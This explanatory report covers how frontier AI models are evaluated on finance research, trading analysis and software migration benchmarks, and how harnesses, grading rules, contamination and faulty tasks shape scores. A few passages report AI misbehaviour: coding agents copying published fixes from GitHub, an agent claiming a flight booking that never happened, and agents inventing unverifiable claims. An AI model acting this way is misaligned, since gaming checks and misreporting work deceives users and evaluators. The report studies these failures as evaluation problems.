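# Testing Frontier AI Models on Finance, Trading Analysis and Software Migration: How the Evaluations Work and What They Show

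## What specialised and long-horizon evaluations are

An evaluation gives an AI model tasks and scores the results. Specialised evaluations use tasks from one profession, such as investment banking, trading or software engineering. Long-horizon evaluations use tasks that have many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours to months. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time) now quote such results when they launch a product, alongside scores on public benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models.

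In June 2026 Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 and passed on reports from three firms that had tried it early. According to the announcement, Fable 5 "compressed months of engineering into days" at the payments company Stripe. The model took one day to carry out a migration across a Ruby codebase of 50 million lines. Anthropic says the same job, done manually, would have occupied "a whole team" for "over two months". A migration moves existing software to a new language, library or design. Hebbia, which sells research software to financial firms, reported that Fable 5 had "the highest score of any model" on its Finance Benchmark, with "substantial gains in document-based reasoning, chart and table interpretation, and problem solving". The trading firm IMC reported that the model "aced their trading-analysis evaluations nearly across the board". Those evaluations covered areas including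 "factual lookup, conceptual reasoning, root-cause analysis, and expected-value analysis".

| Claim | Number | Task list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 50 million lines, one day, over two months | One migration, with no description of the change | A team working by hand; no other model |
| Hebbia | None | None, only three areas of improvement | First among models, without their names or scores |
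| IMC | None | Four types of question, no actual tasks | None |

Anthropic's launch results were more exact for public benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects, compared with 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A figure for Hebbia followed in July, when Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reported a relative accuracy gain of about 20% on one of the firm's tests.

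### Tasks, harness, grader and score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms that fit most of these tests. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader marks the result of each trial. The score combines the marks from all the tasks, usually as an average.

Many of the newer tests examine agents, which are models that use tools over many steps and choose each step themselves. An agent's grade can depend on what the grader checks. For example, an agent that books flights may report a successful booking when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a grader that reads only the agent's final message would pass it.

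The harness consists of the tools, instructions, memory, and limits on time and cost that surround the model. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into its input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness also controls how errors are returned to the model, when to summarise a long history, when to retry and when to stop.

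Network access and computing resources can also change a test's result. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from public Python projects. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. Anthropic ran one model in one harness on the same command-line tasks with six different allowances of computing resources. Success rates rose with the allowance, mainly because fewer trials crashed.

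### Ways of grading

The simplest way to grade an output is to compare it with a known answer. This works for questions such as a company's revenue in one quarter, but overly strict matching can mark good work as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

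An investment memo has no single right answer, so graders mark it against a rubric, a list of separate criteria that often carry weights. Human experts can do the marking, but this is slow and expensive. A second language model, called a model judge, can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, but its marks may vary from one run to the next, especially when the criteria are vague. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, therefore tells evaluators to check a judge against human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that automated marking encourages test designers to focus on whatever a machine can score easily. In a memo, that could be the figures rather than the recommendation.

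Software evaluations can use an executable check, which builds the program and runs it. SWE-bench Verified passes a repair only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to office work and gives partial credit. It divides each task into modules with weights that add up to one, and the score is the total weight of the modules that pass. The score drops to zero if the agent breaks a safety rule, for instance by disclosing sensitive data. In the paper's example, an agent cleans a set of sales data properly but fails the report, worth 0.21, and scores 0.79. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen. On the 274 general tasks, 51% of attempts scored at least 0.80, but only 26% earned full credit.

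Trading tests can score an agent by its profit or loss, which removes the need for an answer key. But luck then affects the score, because an agent can profit in a rising market without choosing its investments well.

### The same model in another harness

A score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can shift it considerably. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, measured this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 did not appear to need Anthropic's harness, since it solved 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. Zhang and colleagues cite an increase from 45.9% to 55.4% on the same benchmark when Claude Opus 4.5 was moved from a standard harness to Anthropic's Claude Code. They argue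 that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) isolated one way that a harness, software with no intelligence of its own, can raise a model's score. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and on a long job the output of old commands fills that window. Lewis compared a harness that supplied the whole conversation with one that shortened older tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a small window of 20,480 tokens (word fragments), the second harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

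Liu and Han give reason to doubt that such gains are typical. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated the same runs. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Some pairings did stand out. OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose responses hit a length limit that OpenCode does not work around, but it led another harness by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Yao and colleagues found that the full-credit rate of the model GLM-5.3 varied by 13.5 points across seven harnesses, but they ran each combination only once, so some of that spread may be chance.

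The large effects seem to come from a poor fit between a particular model and a particular harness, such as a context window that overflows or an answer cut short, so they are hard to predict from another model's results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how this affects rankings, using a coefficient from 0 to 1 that gives the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things ranked. Depending on the benchmark, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems of model plus harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models alone. Such rankings are therefore much more reliable for choosing a finished product than for judging which model is better.

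### Pass rates and their margin of error

An agent's results can vary between runs, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it allowed. The single-attempt pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes with one try at each. Pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced the stricter pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can test several proposed fixes, but an agent that handles customer refunds needs to succeed consistently, which pass^k measures.

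An agent that passes a given task three times in four has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of passing at least once in three attempts, and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing all three times.

This arithmetic applies to a single task. Over a whole benchmark, an agent could also average 75% by always passing three quarters of the tasks and always failing the rest, and then all three measures would equal 75%. Real agents fall between these two cases. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step work with software tools, the model Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8% per attempt. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks, and every time on 58.8%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, those two figures would have been about 98% and 40%. The model passes some tasks almost every time, and it failed all three attempts on about one task in eight.

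The choice of tasks adds a separate uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that pass rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a pass rate of 60% on 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), about 3.5 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from about 53% to 67%. Halving its width would take 800 tasks, which is a lot to ask when each one represents days of expert work.

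The formula applies only when the tasks are unrelated. Ten questions about the same annual report provide less information than ten questions about ten companies, and Miller found that the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage was three times the simple figure. Two models usually attempt the same tasks, so an analyst can take the difference in their scores on each task, which normally gives a narrower interval than treating the two overall scores as separate samples. Even so, a small benchmark can easily miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a gap of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

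### From a score to a conclusion

Validity is the extent to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A reader can conclude that the model did these tasks, that it can do this kind of work, or that it is more capable in general. The Fable 5 announcement includes an example of each. Stripe's migration is one completed job. Anthropic describes Hebbia's benchmark as being for "senior-level reasoning", which is a kind of work. Anthropic also makes a general claim, that Fable 5's "capabilities exceed those of any model we've ever made generally available".

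The easiest of these claims to establish is that a model completed certain tasks. This requires a sound grader, a known harness and some assurance that the agent did not have access to the answers. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and separates it from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval of 53% to 67% describes generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because the 200 tasks are fixed, so there is no uncertainty from sampling them.

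Even if a model's accuracy extends to similar questions, that only partly supports a claim about a kind of work. Questions like those in a finance benchmark may still leave out much of what an analyst does, such as noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing. NAAIMES distinguishes construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, from external validity, which means that the results carry over from test conditions to real ones. A test can have construct validity without external validity. This is the central point of *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which argues that even good evidence that a model has some ability does not show what will happen when a firm uses the model.

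Claims about general capability need the strongest evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws this principle from the theory of educational and psychological testing, in which more abstract conclusions require stronger evidence. High scores on several benchmarks don't always provide it, because scores can agree when the tests share a format rather than a concept. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found cases in which tests with a similar format correlated more closely than tests of the same concept. Using a wider variety of benchmarks helps more than adding similar tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine different benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Under the limited range of harnesses in their data, even unlimited extra tasks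 of the same kind would improve a benchmark's ranking of models by no more than about 0.10.

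## Audits of general leaderboards, and whether they predict specialised work

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a shared benchmark, or by people's votes on their answers. Buyers can use it to quickly draw up a shortlist, but several of the best-known leaderboards have lost credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024, and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew that advice.

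Some defects that auditors have found lower every model's score but leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Others can favour particular developers or make all the models look more useful than they are.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) add that the scores must also be close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, they call it stagnation, because the benchmark might still distinguish later models.

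They measure the bunching with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to score higher.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs its finance benchmark *CorpFin* on new releases because it considers the benchmark saturated, although the top score was only 73.2%, from Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. CorpFin has 858 questions about 43 credit agreements, the contracts under which banks lend to large companies. These agreements are often over 200 pages long.

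The top five models on CorpFin are within 2.3 points of each other, which gives a saturation index of 0.96. That figure depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate, and this reduces CorpFin's 858 questions to 29. With all 858, the index would be 0.34. When they used full question counts on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the order from most to least saturated changed little, so the order is more reliable than the bands.

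Several features of CorpFin could hold scores well below 100%. Some questions ask for an opinion, such as whether a contract defines earnings in an unusual way, and experts could reasonably disagree. One version of the task cuts off the end of any contract too long for the model's context window, so the relevant clause may be missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks the answers and may mark some wrongly. Current models may also share a real weakness with long contracts, in which case CorpFin has only stagnated and could become useful again.

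Vals AI never shares the test questions, but the benchmark still stopped being useful. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found no clear difference between public and private benchmarks, though they studied only four private ones.

### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 public code repositories, which many model developers also use as training data. A model may have seen both a bug report and its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns and tried to get them to reproduce its details. GPT-5 had access to the official fix, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5 that gave too much away.

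GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each recalled the fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter.

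This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. The 31 tasks are worth about 6 percentage points. Memory may also have helped on easier tasks, where it is harder to detect.

### Faulty tasks

Models also fail tasks because the tasks are faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation. That name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix fails if it uses a different one. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes although the task description covers only one.

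SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could score much above 70%. The best score had reached 80.3%, the same figure Anthropic reported for Fable 5, so roughly 10 of those points must have come from tasks OpenAI considers broken. Some of these tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, and the engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. To pass others, a model would have to guess a hidden requirement or remember it. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

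In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such faults are by having an AI agent inspect the instructions, setup and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged 25.7% of the tasks for a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks and 13.2% for mathematics tasks.

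The agent misses some real faults and reports others that don't exist. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 faults. The agent caught 14 of them, and 58% of its findings matched one of the fixes. On two science benchmarks, 50% and 41% of its findings matched known faults. The lists of known faults were incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings were probably real. The 25.7% figure is best read as a rough estimate that could easily be too high.

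Faulty tasks seem to distort scores more than rankings. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. After the correction, models' scores generally rose but their rankings stayed similar (Digital Applied, 2026). The old version would therefore have served almost as well for choosing between models, but it understated how much mathematics AI could do. Rankings aren't always this stable. Wang and colleagues found that some changed when they removed the tasks their agent had flagged.

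### Private testing before release

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a strength β to each model so that the chance of model i beating model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

and converts the strengths into points. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased variants at once and could publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

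This can raise a score even when the variants are equally good, because each measured score includes random error and the highest of several will, on average, exceed the model's true strength. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on the live site by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

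Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and the result depends on how much they assume the variants differ. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. It also says any developer may test variants, and it planned to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing.

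Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a model judge and only 500 fixed prompts, so the result may not apply to live votes. Most of the researchers also work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can improve at Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

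### Graders that accept work users would reject

A user may not want a solution even when the task is sound and the solution passes its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed code changes). They decided whether they would accept each fix without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

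The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the automated test scores. Roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, which better instructions might have prevented. In other cases the fix broke something else or did not solve the problem. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally can, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. The finding still matters to buyers because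 it concerns how much usable work models produce, which a ranking does not measure.

### How well a general score predicts a specialised one

Despite these defects, benchmarks rank models in a broadly similar order. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If faulty tasks and private tuning determined the results, tests with different tasks and graders would be unlikely to produce such similar rankings. A buyer could reasonably conclude that a general ranking already provides much of the information a finance test would.

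Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to estimate how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one common factor explains. The method finds the weighted sum of scores, called a component, that accounts for as much of that variation as possible. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all of its weights were positive. The second was much smaller, with high weights for agentic tasks and negative weights for vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on it, which explains the title. Its statistical significance was borderline, and the remaining components looked like noise.

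The correlation of 0.68 between categories gives a similar figure. Its square is 0.46, so a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for a little under half of the variation in rank on another. That is a large share for a single predictor. Differences between domains could still explain much of the rest, although some of it is measurement error.

General scores probably look more predictive in this data than they would be for a buyer, for two reasons. First, the models span several years. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises the correlations, but a buyer usually chooses among models released within months of each other. Second, Epoch AI's general index, which combines 41 benchmarks, has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but those benchmarks are part of the index, as a new finance test would not be.

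CorpFin's 134 results run from 28.6% to 73.2%, and the models near the bottom are mostly from 2024, as a general index would predict. The order among recent models is less obvious. GPT-5.5 scored 68.4% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 64.4%, a gap that could be chance. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.8 points, which is almost four standard errors if the 858 questions are independent. The questions probably aren't independent, since many share a contract, but someone buying software to read contracts would want to know about a gap of that size.

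Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why the scores agree. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working separately on many skills because customers want all of them. In the first case, models that got better at coding would also get better at finance without special effort. In the second, finance would improve only where developers had trained for it, and a general index could badly mispredict performance on an unusual task such as a trading firm's own exam. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not bring an equal lead in mathematics.

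*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* offers some support for the first. In results from 53 models, a single underlying ability predicted answers to individual knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as two separate abilities did. But all of its benchmarks were single-turn, so the result may not extend to agents that work for hours with tools. Tests with similar formats tended to agree, most clearly when a model judge marked them, which is a reason for caution when one finance test marked that way appears to confirm another. However, that comparison included tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, which are very different from finance tests.

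General indexes are also of little use for predicting absolute performance in a new domain. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index value into an expected score, but it needs existing results on that benchmark to do so. A bank that wants to know what share of a model's memos its staff could use therefore has to grade some memos first.

### Whether specialised benchmarks are more valid

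A domain test can fill these gaps only if it is good, and benchmarks often come with little evidence that they are. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% included material chosen because it was readily available. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested.

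When two reviewers rated the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also predates the finance and long-horizon benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, many of which aim to use more realistic work.

However, realistic work is harder to turn into a sound test. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the agent flagged major faults in 38.4% of tasks from professional benchmarks, nearly three times the rate for coding. The sample was small (eight benchmarks and 1,160 tasks), and the agent's false alarms affect this figure too. Wang and colleagues associate high fault rates with complicated setups and nuanced grading, where an expert can easily leave an assumption unstated. For example, a banker writing a valuation task may not specify which share count to use, and a valuation that another banker would accept may then be marked wrong because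 it doesn't match the answer key.

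## Finance questions marked against expert rubrics

In several finance benchmarks, experts write research questions, then divide a good answer into criteria that a model judge can mark one at a time. A banker writing a question can specify the share count, and a second banker can catch the omission if the first leaves it out, before any model sees the task.

### How experts build the questions

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the first version of Finance Agent, a benchmark run by Vals AI. Experts from banks and investment firms listed the research that analysts commonly do with US company filings. They sorted it into nine types, from looking up a quarter's revenue to financial modelling, and wrote 537 questions. Each question came with an answer, the steps for reaching it and the documents needed. A different expert checked the calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4o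 then turned each answer into separate checks, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

One question asks how the used-car retailer Carvana changed its gross profit per car between 2019 and 2024. The rubric divides the expert's answer into five checks: the 2019 figure ($2,852), the 2024 figure ($7,196), the annual growth rate (20.3%) and two reasons for the increase. A sixth check is whether anything in the response contradicts the expert.

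The answer also has to stay correct over time. "Last quarter" means something different every three months, so Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, an update from early 2026, replaced many such phrases with fixed dates. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a date to every question and leaves out forecasts. This benchmark, from the AI company Samaya, is unrelated to another FrontierFinance that tests computer use. An agent may still find web pages from after the question's date, but those pages shouldn't change the answer to a question about the past.

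Benchmark builders also decide how much to publish. Vals AI released 50 of the original questions, offered 150 privately and kept 337 hidden, and its leaderboard uses only the hidden ones. For the second version, it offers 450 questions for license, with the same mix of types and difficulty as the 450 hidden ones, so a developer could practise on them without seeing the test. FrontierFinance (Samaya) publishes all 220 questions with their 11,543 criteria, so anyone can check them for mistakes and any developer can train on them.

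### Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking

Suppose an answer has five equally weighted criteria, as Carvana's might, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Partial credit counts the share of criteria met, so the agent averages 90%. All-or-nothing marking requires all five, so the agent averages 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The second version of Finance Agent uses a rule between these two. Some of its criteria are dealbreakers, facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain, and a response that misses one scores zero. If one of the five criteria were a dealbreaker, the agent would meet it 90% of the time. Those responses would average 92%, with full marks on that criterion and 90% on the other four. The rest would score zero, so the overall average would be 0.9 × 0.92, or about 83%.

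In practice the criteria are not independent, because an agent that misreads Carvana's 2024 figure will probably get the growth rate wrong too. If all five criteria were always met or missed together, each of these rules would give 90%. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) reports that all-or-nothing scores were 11 to 13 points below partial-credit scores with dealbreakers. As with pass@k and pass^k, the better measure depends on whether anyone will check the work before a firm uses it.

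Credit for intermediate steps makes a larger difference. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built by Rogo, which sells AI software to financial firms. One question is how much Udemy, which sells online courses, would increase its recurring revenue from businesses if its large customers' retention rate applied to all existing customers and new customers added $25 million. The agent has to find the current revenue ($527.20 million) and the retention rate (97%). Multiplying them gives $511.38 million, and the new customers bring the total to $536.38 million, an increase of 1.74%.

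The final percentage is worth 10 of roughly 30 points, so an agent that makes a mistake only in the last division keeps about two thirds of the credit, while a test of the final answer alone would give it nothing. Across ten models, Rogo found that rubric scores were about 16 points higher than final-answer accuracy. Rubric marking also changed the order of the models, helping Gemini 3 Flash, which worked through the steps more methodically than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

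### Finance Agent from v1 to v2.1

Each version of Finance Agent has produced its own set of scores.

| Version | Best model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | o3 | 46.8% | 2025 |
| v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% | 4 May 2026 |
| v2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.86% | 9 June 2026 |
| v2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 29 October 2026 |
| v2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | 19 November 2026 |

The fall in these scores in mid-2026, between a rise and a recovery, came from a change in the benchmark. Vals AI released v2 on 12 May 2026, eight days after the last v1.1 result in the table. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on v1.1 and 51.51% on v2.

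Vals AI had kept the same model but changed almost everything else about the test. It increased the number of questions from 537 to 927 and replaced many simple lookups with harder work, such as comparing the prices paid in past acquisitions. It tightened the tolerance for rounding and introduced dealbreakers. It also replaced three readings by GPT-5.2 with a jury of three different models, and gave agents a calculator and a share-price lookup tool. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each one contributed.

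The move to v2.1 raised scores by different amounts, so no fixed adjustment could convert scores from one version to the other. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 9.3 points, going from 58.59% to 67.85%, while Gemini 4 Argon gained only 2.3 points and reached 67.66%. The two models are level on v2.1, although Argon led by almost seven points on v2.

The original version also produced more than one figure for the same model. The paper weights the nine question types equally, which puts o3 just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 46.8% to 45.9%. Weighting every question equally puts Claude ahead, by 52.0% to 51.4%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error. The Decoder reported 48.3% for o3, possibly because the public leaderboard leaves out questions that the paper included.

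Scores within one version do show a trend. The best result on v2 rose from about 52% at its release to 65.40% in late October, so models improved substantially on this kind of question in under six months. Part of the gain could come from training on similar questions, including the licensed ones.

In the latest results, from 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Gemini 4 Neon second with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 third. The top eight models are within 2.4 points of each other. With 450 questions, the size of v2's hidden set, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the order at the top could easily be chance. The differences in cost are much clearer. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 67.54% at $0.18 per question, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $7.98 per question and came 27th, with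 60.75%.

### Four other designs

Finance Agent mostly tests whether an agent can find and combine figures from public filings. Other benchmarks cover work that it leaves out.

| Benchmark | Finance tasks | Work marked | Best result at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance (Samaya) | 220 | Long research answers | Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of criteria, the most for a general model |
| BigFinanceBench | 928 | Answers, calculations and tool use | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 earned 58.8% of points |
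| Hedge-Bench | 102 | Investment arguments | Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfect in about one attempt in six |
| PRBench | 600 | Replies in a chat | 0.51 out of 1 |

FrontierFinance (Samaya) includes open-ended screening questions, such as which medical technology companies stand to gain or lose from a new US government's policies. The agent has to decide which companies belong in the answer, whereas most Finance Agent questions specify the companies. The best systems met only 33% of the criteria on screening questions and 39% on questions about whole industries and the economy.

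Zhang and colleagues also varied the harness. GPT-5.5 met 20.7% of all criteria with only its built-in web search, and 43.5% in an adapted version of the Finance Agent v2 harness, which adds tools such as a search of company filings. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 33.0% to 45.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, scoring 30.7% with web search and 30.5% with the finance tools. Samaya's own system, in its own harness, scored highest overall at 56.0%.

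BigFinanceBench is the most thorough of these tests at checking how an agent reached its answer. Its 52 authors, mostly current and former bankers and private equity investors, wrote 15,656 criteria, and 12 reviewers checked their work. The judges see the agent's searches and calculations as well as its answer, so they can tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess. They mark each criterion yes or no, and each must make sense on its own so that one mistake doesn't affect how the others are marked.

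Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) build each task in *Hedge-Bench* from a phone call between two investment analysts. They arrange and record the call, in which the analysts discuss a company they both know. The agent receives a folder of documents and a broad topic, such as the value of the satellite company Iridium's radio frequencies to the military, and has to work out which questions matter. The rubric contains three or four themes, each divided into specific points that the analysts made. An agent covers a theme by making most of those points, and a perfect score also requires it to reconcile conflicting evidence.

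Hedge-Bench also checks every factual claim against the documents that the agent cites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score, but 88.7% of its attempts contained at least one claim that the judge could not verify. GPT-5.5 scored somewhat lower, and 36.6% of its attempts contained such a claim. A rubric that checks only for the expected facts would miss this difference, because an agent can include all of them and invent others.

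*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tests models' advice in finance and law. About 30% of its tasks are conversations with several turns, and about a quarter of the finance tasks come from non-expert users. Criteria carry weights from −10 to 10, so a model loses points for harmful or irrelevant material, such as discussing a section of the tax code that does not apply. Some criteria cover how well the model handles uncertainty or discloses risks. The models answer without tools in the main test, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they do research. The scores also date from November 2025, when GPT-5 was among the leaders.

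None of these benchmarks asks for a finished spreadsheet or slide deck, as BankerToolBench does.

### Where the results conflict

Hedge-Bench and BigFinanceBench appeared in the same month and tested several of the same models, but Hedge-Bench reports success in fewer than 16% of attempts, while BigFinanceBench reports a top score of 58.8%. Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely earned a perfect score on Hedge-Bench, but it covered 56.4% of the themes, and on BigFinanceBench it scored within 0.3 points of the leaders. These two partial scores measure different work, so their closeness may be a coincidence, but they don't support the idea that models are far worse at investment reasoning than at research.

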